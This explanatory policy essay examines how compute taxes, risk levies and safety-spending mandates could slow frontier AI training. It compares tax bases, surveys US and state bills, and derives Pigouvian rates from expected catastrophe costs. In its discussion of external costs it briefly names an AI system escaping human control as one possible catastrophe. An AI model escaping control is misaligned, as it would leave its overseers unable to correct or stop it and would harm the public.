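# Compute taxes and risk levies as a way to slow frontier AI training

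## How a tax could slow AI training

Compute taxes, risk levies and safety-spending mandates are proposed ways for governments to slow the training of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems by making it more expensive. Unlike a ban or a pause, they would let a company train what it likes as long as it pays. They would apply to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They would raise the cost of compute, which means the chips used to build and run AI systems and the calculations done on them.

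### What a training run consumes

Training is the computation that produces or improves a model. A developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks and software strengthens the behavior that led to success.

If everyone on Earth did one calculation per second, a frontier training run would take them about 400 million years, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Developers finish in months by running many thousands of specialised chips at once. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and 750 million litres of water, and cost $490 million. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI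 assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million and multiplying the high ends gives about $1.2 billion, so outsiders can only roughly estimate the cost of even a well-known run. Both models are well over a year old.

The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for a small part of a developer's research and development compute spending. Before that run, developers also spend compute on smaller trial runs, on generating artificial training data, and on training models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. Their estimates for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6 and 12.3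 percent. The sample is only three companies and the error bars are wide, but a tax on final runs alone would probably miss most of the spending.

Developers split their compute among three competing uses: serving customers, capability research and safety research. Serving customers is a form of inference, which means running a finished model, whether for customers or inside the company. Capability research covers the experiments and training meant to make models more capable, while safety research looks for ways to keep models from causing harm. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 give the best recent view of the split. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. The outlet estimates that free access to Anthropic's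 Claude models took at most another $640 million, and that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion.

Anthropic treats compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it is divided, so it is unclear how much of that last sum goes to safety research. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) judges from rough staffing estimates that investment in safety roles looks negligible next to the money spent on more powerful systems. However, this is an opinion column based on headcount, which is a poor guide to how compute is used.

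### External cost and Pigou's remedy

An external cost is harm that an activity causes to people other than those who carry it out. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that markets fail when prices leave out part of what an activity costs society, and he used industrial smoke as an example (Faivre and Cen, 2026, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*). The standard remedy, which goes back to Pigou, is a tax that adds the missing cost to the price.

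In an invented example, a factory's first batch of the day earns a profit of $100, the second $80, the third $60, the fourth $40 and the fifth $20. Each batch also does $50 of smoke damage to the neighbours. The owner doesn't pay for the damage and so makes all five batches, which gives the town a net gain of $50 ($300 of profit minus $250 of damage). When the town charges a tax of $50 a batch, the last two batches become unprofitable and the owner stops at three. The net gain rises to $90 ($240 of pre-tax profit minus $150 of damage). The $150 of tax doesn't change this total because it only moves from the owner to the town. This is a Pigouvian tax, which is a tax equal to the external cost of one more unit, meaning the cost that unit imposes on others. With a tax of $30 the owner would make four batches, and with a tax of $70 only two. The town's gain would be $80 in both cases, and zero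 if the factory closed.

A frontier developer is like the factory owner in that it keeps the profits from a stronger model while everyone shares the risk of a catastrophe, such as a pandemic engineered with a model's help or a system that escapes human control. Its shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, and other people bear any damage beyond that. For Anthropic, that limit would be about $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, its likely value at listing according to October 2026 reports cited in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Founders and staff would also suffer in a global catastrophe, but they would bear only a tiny share of the total harm.

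Developers acknowledge the danger. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, in which the company tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" and that it cannot assure them its precautions will work. Companies write such passages partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. It does show that Anthropic acknowledges the worst outcome of its work and is continuing anyway, though it could never pay for the damage.

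That argument explains why developers might train too much, but a further step is needed to explain why they might train too fast. A developer that releases a stronger model a month before its rival wins the rival's customers, while society only gets to use the model a month earlier, so the private reward for speed is larger than the public one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi takes the same prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over much of the work of building AI. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of competing laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow development if that becomes necessary. They did not ask for a tax, but their request makes most sense if they doubt that any one company would slow down by itself.

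One objection to a corrective tax is that AI also has benefits that spill over to others, and Pigou's reasoning applies to those too. A customer may gain far more from a model than the subscription costs, and other researchers learn from published results. If these spillover benefits exceed the external cost, developers train too little and the right policy is a subsidy. The case for a tax therefore depends on how large the external cost is, and Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of an AI catastrophe inherently speculative.

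Some training runs also add more danger than others. A reader commenting on *Data Taxation*, a proposal for slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence, argued that the first company to train a model of a new strength adds more danger than the companies that later train something similar. The reader contrasted this with traffic, where a thousand motorists do about a thousand times the harm of one. A flat charge per calculation would not reflect these differences between training runs.

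### Four instruments

A compute tax is a charge on AI chips, on the calculations they perform, or on a close stand-in such as data-centre electricity or revenue. The tax base is whichever of these the government measures and taxes. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* describes a broad version that would apply to every unit of computation behind AI and robotics. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions a tax on each company's total FLOPs (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps that make up training).

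A risk levy is a charge whose rate rises with the assessed danger of a developer or model. Two companies with identical chips would pay different amounts if evaluators judged one company's models easier to steal or misuse.

A safety-spending mandate requires a developer to devote a minimum share of its money or compute to safety work. It raises no revenue for the government, and it slows capability research only to the extent that it diverts resources from that research.

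A quantity limit sets how much of an activity the law allows, for instance by capping the compute in a training run or pausing all runs above some size. The cost of complying with the limit is uncertain. A tax instead sets a price on the activity, and it is uncertain how much of it companies will still do at that price.

Governments have some experience using training compute as a legal threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) traces the idea from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked, to the European Union's AI Act and a California bill that the governor vetoed. In these texts, crossing the threshold triggers duties such as reporting or risk assessment, but not a payment or a prohibition.

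### From a higher price to slower progress

According to Faivre and Cen, a company can respond to a corrective tax by cutting back the taxed activity, switching to a less harmful substitute, or passing the cost on to customers. For AI training, this suggests four ways a charge could slow progress, none of them certain to work.

The simplest way a tax could slow AI training is by making training runs smaller. When compute costs more, the least promising experiments are no longer worth running, and a developer may settle for a smaller final run. How far it cuts back depends on the price elasticity, the percentage fall in the amount bought when the price rises by one percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent price rise reduces purchases by about 5 percent. Existing contracts could weaken the effect. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether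 or not it uses the capacity, so a tax on future chip purchases would leave it with plenty of compute already under contract. A tax on calculations would still apply to that compute, but a developer may respond by finding methods that need fewer calculations. A tax on smoke is meant to encourage cleaner processes, but a more efficient AI training method can deliver the same dangerous capability for a smaller tax bill.

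A tax could also delay training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A tax that doubled the price of compute would halve the amount that money buys. If the budget tripled every year and OpenAI did not change it in response to the tax, its compute would stay about seven and a half months behind the untaxed path. This delay would make people safer if researchers used the extra months to make the next generation of models less dangerous, which would lower the hazard (the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet). Otherwise, the same danger would arrive seven and a half months later.

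A tax might make some competitors drop out. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, while MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million over roughly comparable twelve-month periods, by Denain and Wu's count. A uniform tax would take the same percentage of each company's compute spending, but a company with thin reserves would be more likely to quit. If companies close behind the leader dropped out, there could be less pressure to hurry, but losing a company far behind would do little because it was not setting the pace.

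The remaining route is to move money into safety. A plain compute tax does not do this, and may even do the reverse, since it raises the price of a safety experiment by as much as that of a capability experiment. The government would have to exempt safety work, give credits for it, or spend the tax revenue on it. Exemptions and credits allow finer targeting, as Faivre and Cen note, but they also lead to disputes over what counts as safety research and give developers a strong incentive to label other research as safety research.

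All four routes can also fail if training moves abroad. Leakage is the share of one country's reduction that is offset by increased activity in another. If a tax cuts training at home by 100 units and training abroad rises by 40 units as a result, leakage is 40 percent.

### Other reasons to tax AI

Most people who propose AI taxes want something other than slower training. Interest in such taxes grew quickly in the spring of 2026, and much of it was about jobs. The economist Anton Korinek told the Wall Street Journal that half a year earlier people heard of the idea only "in very select circles" (quoted in Albrecht 2026, *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*). Business Report, summarising the Journal's coverage, reported that supporters disagreed over whether a tax should redistribute wealth, slow automation or fund social services.

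Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants an excise tax on data centres, mainly to offset household electricity bills and share the gains from AI, according to Jacobs's *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*. IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* argues that a tax would be fair because many countries tax workers more heavily than the machines that might replace them. PYMNTS cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who suggests that correcting this imbalance directly could do more than a new tax on computing.

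"Slowing AI" can mean slowing the training of stronger models or slowing automation, the use of models in place of workers. The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson has called a compute tax a sensible way to slow automation, as the Cato Institute (2026) reports. Most of the compute that automation needs is for inference. A tax on inference alone could protect some jobs while developers kept training stronger models, although it would also reduce the revenue that pays for training. If only training were taxed, the next model would be delayed, but employers could still replace people with the current one.

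The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* argues that raising revenue and slowing AI also conflict, since a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, and one that raises substantial revenue probably slows little. This is right at the extremes but too strong in the middle. In the factory example, revenue peaks at a charge just under $60, when the owner still makes three batches and pays almost $180. Below that peak, raising the charge can both increase revenue and reduce smoke. Above $100, both the smoke and the revenue stop. A finance ministry would therefore choose a charge just under $60, while someone who wanted no smoke at all would choose one above $100.

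A charge too small to slow AI developers could still pay for oversight. According to Faivre and Cen, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests frontier models, was due to receive up to $10 million in the 2026 budget. A 1% charge on Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 would have raised about $90 million.

Opponents of a compute tax often assume that it would slow AI, and count this against it. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that automation lowers prices and eventually creates jobs, so governments should help workers adapt instead. This answers the concern about job losses but not the concern about catastrophe, because retraining workers would not reduce that risk.

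As of December 2026, no country is known to tax training compute in order to slow AI training, though only a check of every national tax code could rule out such a tax. The most similar measures have other purposes. Virginia has approved a tax on data-centre electricity, and IPS Journal describes a 15 percent US fee on sales of certain AI chips to China, which is part of export control. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI-specific taxes among the risks to its business, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. On 20 November 2026, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, according to WOKV's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. He wants them to build at home, not more slowly, and he warned at the same event that slower construction would make the United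 States lose its lead in AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas*.

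## What a compute tax could be charged on

To tax compute, a government must first choose what to measure. Faivre and Cen divide the design of an AI tax into five choices: the policy objective, the tax base, the taxpayer, the instrument and the rate. If the objective is to slow the training of frontier models, the base should grow with the compute a developer uses for capability research, and it should be hard for the developer to reduce the base without reducing that compute. Most existing levies and bills meet these criteria poorly because their sponsors mainly want to raise money, and measuring electricity use or checking a company's accounts is enough for that.

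The choice of taxpayer matters less than it first appears. Faivre and Cen list the developer, the company that deploys the model in a product, and the owner of the data centre where the chips run as possible taxpayers. For example, Anthropic rents compute from Google and Amazon. If the government taxed those two companies, they would try to add the tax to Anthropic's rent, although a fixed-price contract might stop them for a few years.

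### Chips

Chips are easiest to count when they are sold. The seller issues an invoice, customs officers see imports, and a tax office can compare the seller's books with the buyer's. The buyer can pay the tax at purchase, or the seller can pay it and raise the price.

Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales taxes that would otherwise apply to AI chips. Virginia's exemption from a sales tax of at least 5.3 percent is projected to cost $1.6 billion a year, according to the Associated Press' *Virginia Officials Debate Whether It's Time to Scrap Tax Breaks* (2026). That implies about $30 billion of untaxed purchases annually. The state Senate voted in early 2026 to end the exemption. An industry group, the Data Center Coalition, warned that this would "effectively halt investment". Lawmakers kept the exemption, so the warning was not tested.

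Bloomberg Government's *California Data Center Bill Shows Skepticism of Development Costs* describes some other states that have gone further. Washington ended its exemption for replacement servers on 1 July 2026, and an Arizona bill would repeal all of that state's data-centre exemptions. In 2025, Florida ended its exemption only for data centres that can draw less than 100 megawatts of electrical power, so the large sites that frontier training needs can still claim it.

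Exemptions also leave gaps in the records that a chip tax would rely on. Bret Fanning, the director of Wyoming's revenue department, told a legislative committee that companies' returns list their sales and the tax they collected, but not what they bought tax-free, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Lawmakers consider higher taxes for data centers* (2026). The committee also considered moving data centres from the 9.5 percent commercial class of property tax to the 11.5 percent industrial class, which would raise their tax bills by roughly 20 percent. Members mostly discussed how large a site must be to count as a data centre. In September 2026 they voted not to forward the draft and planned to return to it in November.

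Alberta has the clearest example of a charge on AI hardware itself. Under a plan the Canadian province confirmed in 2025, grid-connected data centres that draw 75 megawatts or more will owe a 2 percent levy on their computer hardware from 31 December 2026. According to the legal-commentary site Mondaq, owners can subtract the levy from their Alberta corporate income tax, so it adds a net cost only for those that make too little profit to offset it. Alberta designed the levy to collect money early without driving investors away, and it will do almost nothing to slow profitable companies because they get the money back.

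The 15 percent US fee on certain AI chips sold to China, which IPS Journal describes, is also charged on the sale of the hardware. It applies to chips that leave the country, so it does not raise the cost of training in the United States.

The main weakness of a chip tax is that the same chip can be used to train models or serve customers, and the invoice does not show which. A developer can also avoid the tax by buying chips before it begins, or reduce it by keeping chips longer. For example, a developer that owns 100,000 chips and replaces each after four years buys 25,000 a year. If it keeps each chip for five years, it buys 20,000 a year and pays a fifth less tax while owning just as many chips. Its training would still slow somewhat, since older chips do fewer calculations per second, but by less than the fall in purchases suggests.

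Congress could also raise the cost of chips without creating a new tax, by ending bonus depreciation for them. This federal rule lets a company deduct the full price of equipment from its taxable profit in the year of purchase, instead of spreading the deduction over several years. Suppose a company pays the 21 percent federal corporate tax, discounts future money at 8 percent a year and buys $100 of chips. Deducting everything at once saves it $21 now. Deducting a fifth of the price now and a fifth in each of the next four years saves $4.20 each time, which is worth about $18.10 today. Losing bonus depreciation would therefore cost this company about $2.90 per $100 of chips. A developer with no taxable profit gets little from the deduction, so it would lose little.

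Several bills would deny data centres the tax deduction known as bonus depreciation. U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 21 July 2026, would deny it to AI data centres and make operators report their electricity and water use. According to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), a data centre could keep the deduction by meeting a strict enough green-building standard. Representative Kristen McDonald Rivet's House bill would apply to data centres above 50 megawatts. *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), by the law firm Akin, cites an estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years.

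The Tax Foundation, a think tank that produced the estimate, objects that such bills make arbitrary distinctions between companies and may push AI investment overseas. Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* adds that an immediate deduction treats investment neutrally and is not a subsidy, so lawmakers should not withdraw it from one industry. That is a fair objection to a bill presented only as removing favours, but it has less force against a Pigouvian tax, which departs from neutrality on purpose.

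### Electricity

Utilities already meter electricity, which makes it the easiest base to verify. According to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026), Virginia's budget compromise kept the equipment exemption and added the country's first excise (a tax on a particular good or activity) on data centres' electricity use. The state Senate had earlier proposed an impact fee to cover some of the industry's environmental damage, as Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* reported in June 2026.

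At the federal level, Senator Warren's excise would charge larger data centres more, but she has not named a rate. NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* reports that critics worry it would discourage growth of the power grid. Representative Andrea Salinas put the idea into a bill in August, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026), which would create a federal excise on data-centre electricity. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) has asked senators to add an energy excise to the revenue tax they are already considering, and to lower the excise for operators that bring down household electricity rates.

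An electricity tax would have to be very high to affect training, because electricity is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. At an assumed price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity cost about $22 million, or 4 percent of the total. A tax that doubled the price of electricity would have made the run only about 4 percent more expensive. Adding 10 percent would have required a tax of about 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than twice the assumed price of the electricity.

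Meter readings also don't show how much electricity went to training rather than inference, or to AI rather than other computing. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity used to run a search engine counts as AI-related if the search results later become training data. Lawmakers who want to slow training could tax all data-centre electricity and accept that the tax will also fall on video streaming and online banking. Or they could ask operators to divide up their own use, but the tax would then depend again on what operators report.

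Developers could respond to an electricity tax by buying newer chips that do more calculations per kilowatt-hour, whereas a chip tax would discourage such purchases. They could also generate their own power, so the law would need to cover on-site generation as well as grid electricity. Alberta's hardware levy has this gap because it covers only grid-connected sites, although the operators of most large data centres still want a grid connection as a backup.

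A government could tax the power capacity that a data centre reserves instead of the power it uses. Faivre and Cen expect a tax on reserved capacity to encourage steadier demand. It would discourage an extra training run less than a tax on use would, because a developer that has already reserved the power pays the same whether or not it trains. Ohio's electricity tariff, which is not a tax, works similarly. It makes large data centres pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

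### Data-centre revenue

The most developed federal proposal comes from Senator Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), an August white paper by the committee's Democratic staff, describes a tax at a "low single-digit rate" on US data centres' gross receipts, which are everything a business takes in before it subtracts costs. The operator, generally the company that runs the site and can sell its services, would pay the tax. Wyden released draft legislation on 23 October, according to the committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). According to Mayer Brown, the draft leaves the rate "to be determined" but sets a higher one for data centres that serve hyperscalers, the large cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

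A revenue tax would miss training that a company does in its own data centre, because the company doesn't bill itself for the work. To cover this case, the committee staff proposed "deemed minimum gross receipts". The tax office would add up a portion of the cost of the buildings and equipment, the year's rent, wages and electricity, and a profit markup typical of the technology industry. The operator would pay tax on this sum or its actual receipts, whichever was larger. Under the white paper's rules, a large developer would therefore pay even if it trained in its own data centre.

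Suppose such a developer has yearly costs of $1 billion for equipment and buildings and $300 million for rent, wages and electricity, and the markup is 20 percent. Its deemed receipts are $1.56 billion. A 3 percent tax on them comes to about $47 million, or 3.6 percent of those costs. The revenue tax therefore works as a tax on the cost of compute, which is much closer to what someone trying to slow training would want.

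The deemed minimum would apply only to large companies. The staff's example thresholds are $25 billion of data-centre assets at their original purchase price for an operator, and $2 billion a year of spending on data-centre services for a customer. If such a customer uses more than half of a data centre's services, the minimum would apply to that data centre whoever owns it. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in half a year, so it would almost certainly count as a large customer.

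A smaller company that owns its chips could owe little or no tax on the models it trains with them. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the 100,000 H100s at the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5 would cost $3 billion. Even if the building and cabling brought the total to $9 billion, the owner would remain far below $25 billion. Today's leading developers have passed these amounts, but companies one or two generations behind them are still below them.

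The tax proposed in the white paper would also favour older chips. For all but the largest companies, it would shrink by the share of a site's assets dating from before 2024. In the staff's example, a data centre with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20 percent less. The staff want to spare data centres that predate the construction boom, but chips from 2023 can still train models. They left the treatment of data centres abroad for later, though they propose to tax services to US customers from data centres in space.

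A tax on revenue takes a larger share of profit from businesses with thin margins. A 3 percent tax takes 30 percent of a data centre's profit if its margin is 10 percent, but 6 percent if its margin is 50 percent. Cato Institute (2026) calculated that at a 10 percent margin, a 3 percent tax would bring the total tax rate above 100 percent of profits in four of the 12 jurisdictions it examined, and counts this against the proposal. The effect on slowing training is mixed. Unlike a profits tax, a revenue tax would also apply to a developer that makes no profit, but independent data centres with small margins might close while the richest developers carried on.

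Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed in a white paper a 10 percent excise on data-centre gross revenue, according to Mayer Brown. If his proposal lacks something like Wyden's deemed minimum, a developer could avoid the higher rate by owning its data centres instead of renting them.

Senator Bernie Moreno's RECLAIM Act would tax the incentives that state and local governments give to large AI data centres at 100 percent of their value, although news coverage often groups it with the revenue taxes. A company that had received $50 million in local tax breaks would owe $50 million, so the bill would cancel subsidies without adding a charge on compute. The law firm Mayer Brown also lists it among the bills that would prohibit bonus depreciation for data centres, while Akin, another law firm, says it contains a "sense of Congress", a statement without legal force, in favour of a prohibition.

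Wyden's draft would also deny data centres the federal research credit, which lowers a company's tax in proportion to certain research spending. According to Akin, House members from both parties asked the Treasury on 14 October 2026 to examine reports that companies had claimed the credit for data-centre development. Repealing the credit could raise the after-tax cost of some AI research, but it covers many kinds of research, so it would be a poor measure of training.

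### Passing a tax through Congress

A tax has an easier path through the US Senate than most other laws that could slow AI. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, which opponents can use to block a final vote. On 30 September 2026, a modest bill on who pays for grid upgrades failed with 57 votes, after passing the House 417 to 3, according to the Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026).

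Budget reconciliation avoids this hurdle, as Faivre and Cen point out. The House and Senate first agree on a budget resolution that tells their committees to change taxes or spending by set amounts. The committees then write a bill to meet those targets. A 1974 law limits Senate debate on that bill to 20 hours, so its supporters don't need 60 votes to end debate and can pass it with a simple majority.

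Reconciliation is only for budget measures. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that does not change taxes or spending, or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other purpose. A compute tax that raised billions of dollars would probably survive such an objection, but a safety-spending mandate probably would not, because the money never passes through the government. A tax high enough to stop training would raise almost nothing, and opponents could argue that it was a ban in the form of a tax.

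Akin expects Senate Democrats to hold 55 or 56 seats in 2027, which is enough to pass a bill through reconciliation, but President Trump could veto the bill, and an override would need two-thirds of both chambers. Mayer Brown therefore thinks data-centre taxes are more likely to pass as part of legislation that Congress has to approve anyway. Its examples include the next highway bill, which needs over $100 billion of new revenue, and the debt-limit vote in the second half of 2027. Akin expects lawmakers to start with the tax breaks, because some Republicans also want to end them, and to find a new excise harder to pass.

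### Tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. AI companies charge business customers for the tokens that a model reads and writes, so their billing systems already count them. The developer would pay a token tax and pass some of it on to customers. Faivre and Cen report that Korinek and Lockwood consider tokens as a tax base, alongside consumption, capital, compute and AI services. Korinek and Lockwood are asking how governments can raise and redistribute money as AI shifts income towards the owners of capital, which is a different problem from slowing training.

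A tax on tokens sold would miss most of a frontier developer's compute. Serving paying customers took about 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The tax would affect training only by reducing the developer's revenue. It would not cover tokens used by the developer's own researchers, even when the model is writing code for its successor.

A flat charge per token could also steer customers towards the most capable models. A tax of $1 per million tokens would triple the price of a small model that costs 50 cents per million, but would raise the price of a large model that costs $20 per million by only 5 percent. Developers also decide how their models split text into tokens, so they could lower their tax bills by using longer, and therefore fewer, tokens. A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid both problems.

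A token tax does reach one kind of training, called distillation, in which a company copies some of a larger model's abilities by buying its answers and training a smaller model on them. The company would pay tax on the tokens in those answers, but at $1 per million tokens, the tax on 10 billion tokens would be only $10,000.

### Training data

In *Data Taxation*, Sammet and Wale propose to tax training directly through the size of the model and the amount of data that goes into it. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In the simplest version of their formula, the tax is:

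tax = rate × number of parameters × bytes of new training data

A tax could be charged on a model's parameter count multiplied by the amount of data used to train it, with rates that vary by type of data and an exemption for models below a threshold. This would keep the tax low for a narrow program trained on huge amounts of medical images but with few parameters. A flat charge per byte would tax that program as much as a frontier model trained on the same amount of data.

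Sammet and Wale illustrate the rate with ChatGPT, which they describe as having 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text. To collect $1 billion from such a model, the government would charge about $1.30 for every 10 quadrillion pairs of one parameter and one byte. They say this tax would be 200 times the cost of the training run. At the same rate, the tax on a small model that detects skin cancer would be very low.

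Their example also shows how much the tax depends on what counts as training data. Faivre and Cen put the training data of GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model in question, at about 240 billion unique tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about one terabyte, not 45. Developers collect far more text than they keep, so the difference may come from whether the text is counted before or after filtering. At the rate that raises $1 billion from 45 terabytes, one terabyte would raise about $22 million, so a developer would naturally report the smaller amount.

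Sammet and Wale deal with splitting by making each company pay for the data it adds. If one company trains a model on half the data and another trains it on the rest, their payments add up to the tax on a single run. To stop developers from training a large model in many small steps that each stay below the threshold, they would also require each model to carry a record of the data already used on it. A developer could not change one number in a trained model and call it new, because Sammet and Wale define a new model as one that starts from constant or random numbers.

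They also considered a tax that rises steeply with model size, to single out the most dangerous models, but they mostly prefer the simple version. Suppose the government sets a prohibitive tax of $1 trillion at the size it thinks dangerous, and then someone achieves the same abilities with half the parameters. Under the simple formula, the tax halves to $500 billion, which still nobody could pay. Under a steep enough formula, it might fall by a factor of a million. A steep rate therefore works only if regulators know the dangerous size in advance, and better algorithms keep changing that size.

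Sammet and Wale would require companies to keep logs from their chips for at least a year so that their reports can be checked. The logs would show which model ran, who ran it and how much data passed through. Turning off the logging would count as serious tax evasion. The requirement is realistic for rented chips because data-centre companies already keep similar records to bill their customers. Logs are harder to verify when the developer owns the chips, because the developer then keeps the logs.

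Newer training methods make data a less reliable tax base. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data by attempting tasks, and a developer can use enormous amounts of compute with a small set of tasks. Developers can also train a model on the same text several times. A tax on data would miss a growing part of training unless the law counted every attempt and every pass through the text.

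### Calculations

Taxing calculations avoids the question of what counts as data. A common rule of thumb is that a training run on text takes six calculations per parameter per token. If tokens have a roughly constant length in bytes, Sammet and Wale's simple formula is close to a tax on calculations for a model trained on its data once. Taxing calculations directly would also cover repeated passes over the data and reinforcement learning.

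A tax office could estimate the number of calculations in a training run from its chip-hours. The H100 does at most about a million billion calculations per second in the usual 16-bit arithmetic, and developers might achieve 40 percent of that. On those assumptions, the 246 million chip-hours that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 come to about 3.5 × 10^26 calculations. A tax of $1 per billion billion calculations would have added about $350 million to a run that cost $490 million. At a fixed rate, this tax would rise relative to the cost of computing as calculations keep getting cheaper, whereas a percentage tax on chip prices would fall with those prices.

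A tax on calculations applies equally to old and new chips, so developers could not avoid it by using older ones. Splitting up a training run would help them only if the tax applied above a threshold for each run. If the threshold were 10^26 calculations, a developer could divide a run of 3 × 10^26 into three stages, save the model after each and call the next a new run. The government could prevent this by counting all the calculations a company and its affiliates perform in a year. An annual total would also include the smaller experiments and unreleased models that, Denain and Wu estimate, made up about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024.

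The hardest part of defining the tax base is separating training from inference. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing attempts, which is the same computation as answering a customer. The developer adjusts the parameters afterwards. If the law taxed only the adjustments, developers would shift work into producing attempts, or have a finished large model write training text for a smaller one. Distillation would also become more attractive, especially if the large model predates the tax. A tax meant to slow capability research has to cover these uses of inference.

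Better algorithms weaken all six tax bases to some degree, because they let a developer train an equally capable model and pay less tax. The government can raise the rate as methods improve, but it will usually learn of an improvement after the developer does.

### The base that best reaches training

Calculations are the best base for slowing training, if the government taxes a company's total and not only the runs it labels as training. One way to exempt the compute that serves customers would be to tax all of a developer's compute and refund the tax on whatever part the developer can prove it used for outside customers. It is safer to make the developer prove the sales because they leave contracts, invoices and payments, while capability research leaves mostly internal records. Based on Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026, about two-thirds of its compute spending would still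 be taxed, or more if free users did not count as customers.

Developers would look for ways around this too. One could sell model access to a friendly company and buy back the answers as training data, so the refund would need rules against sales between partners. The taxed part would also include safety research unless the government exempted it. Auditors would need access to chip-hour records at every large data centre, and could use electricity meters and chip sales to check whether the records were complete. Neither check could replace the records, but a company that bought 100,000 chips and reported the work of 20,000 would have to explain the difference.

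Until a tax office can audit calculations, taxing the cost of running a data centre is a reasonable substitute. Wyden's deemed minimum already puts a taxable value on compute that a large company uses for itself. Congress could turn it into a tax that falls mainly on research and training by lowering the thresholds, dropping the allowance for older equipment and adding a refund for sales to outside customers.

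## Setting the rate from expected harm

Once a government has chosen what to tax, it has to set a rate. A training run may never cause a catastrophe, so a Pigouvian tax on it has to equal the expected harm, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If the government taxes calculations, the rate is:

tax per calculation = (added probability of catastrophe × loss) ÷ calculations in the run

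The added probability is the chance of a catastrophe if the run goes ahead, minus the chance if it doesn't.

### One run, two tax bills

Suppose a training run adds one in 10,000 to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The run's expected external cost is $1 billion. If the run takes 3.5 × 10^26 calculations, roughly the figure for Grok 4, the levy is about $2.90 per billion billion calculations. It would raise the cost of a $490 million run to about $1.5 billion. A rich developer could pay that, and would if it expected the model to earn more.

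Now suppose the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and the government values each life at $1 million. The loss would be $8,000 trillion, and the external cost of the same run would be $800 billion. That is about 1,600 times what the run costs and 16 times OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026. No developer would pay a tax that large, so it would work as a ban and raise nothing. If the assumptions are right, the ban is justified unless the run's benefits exceed $800 billion.

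A value of $1 million per life is not especially high. US agencies that write safety rules value an American life at $10 million or more, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At $10 million per life, the tax on the run would be $8 trillion.

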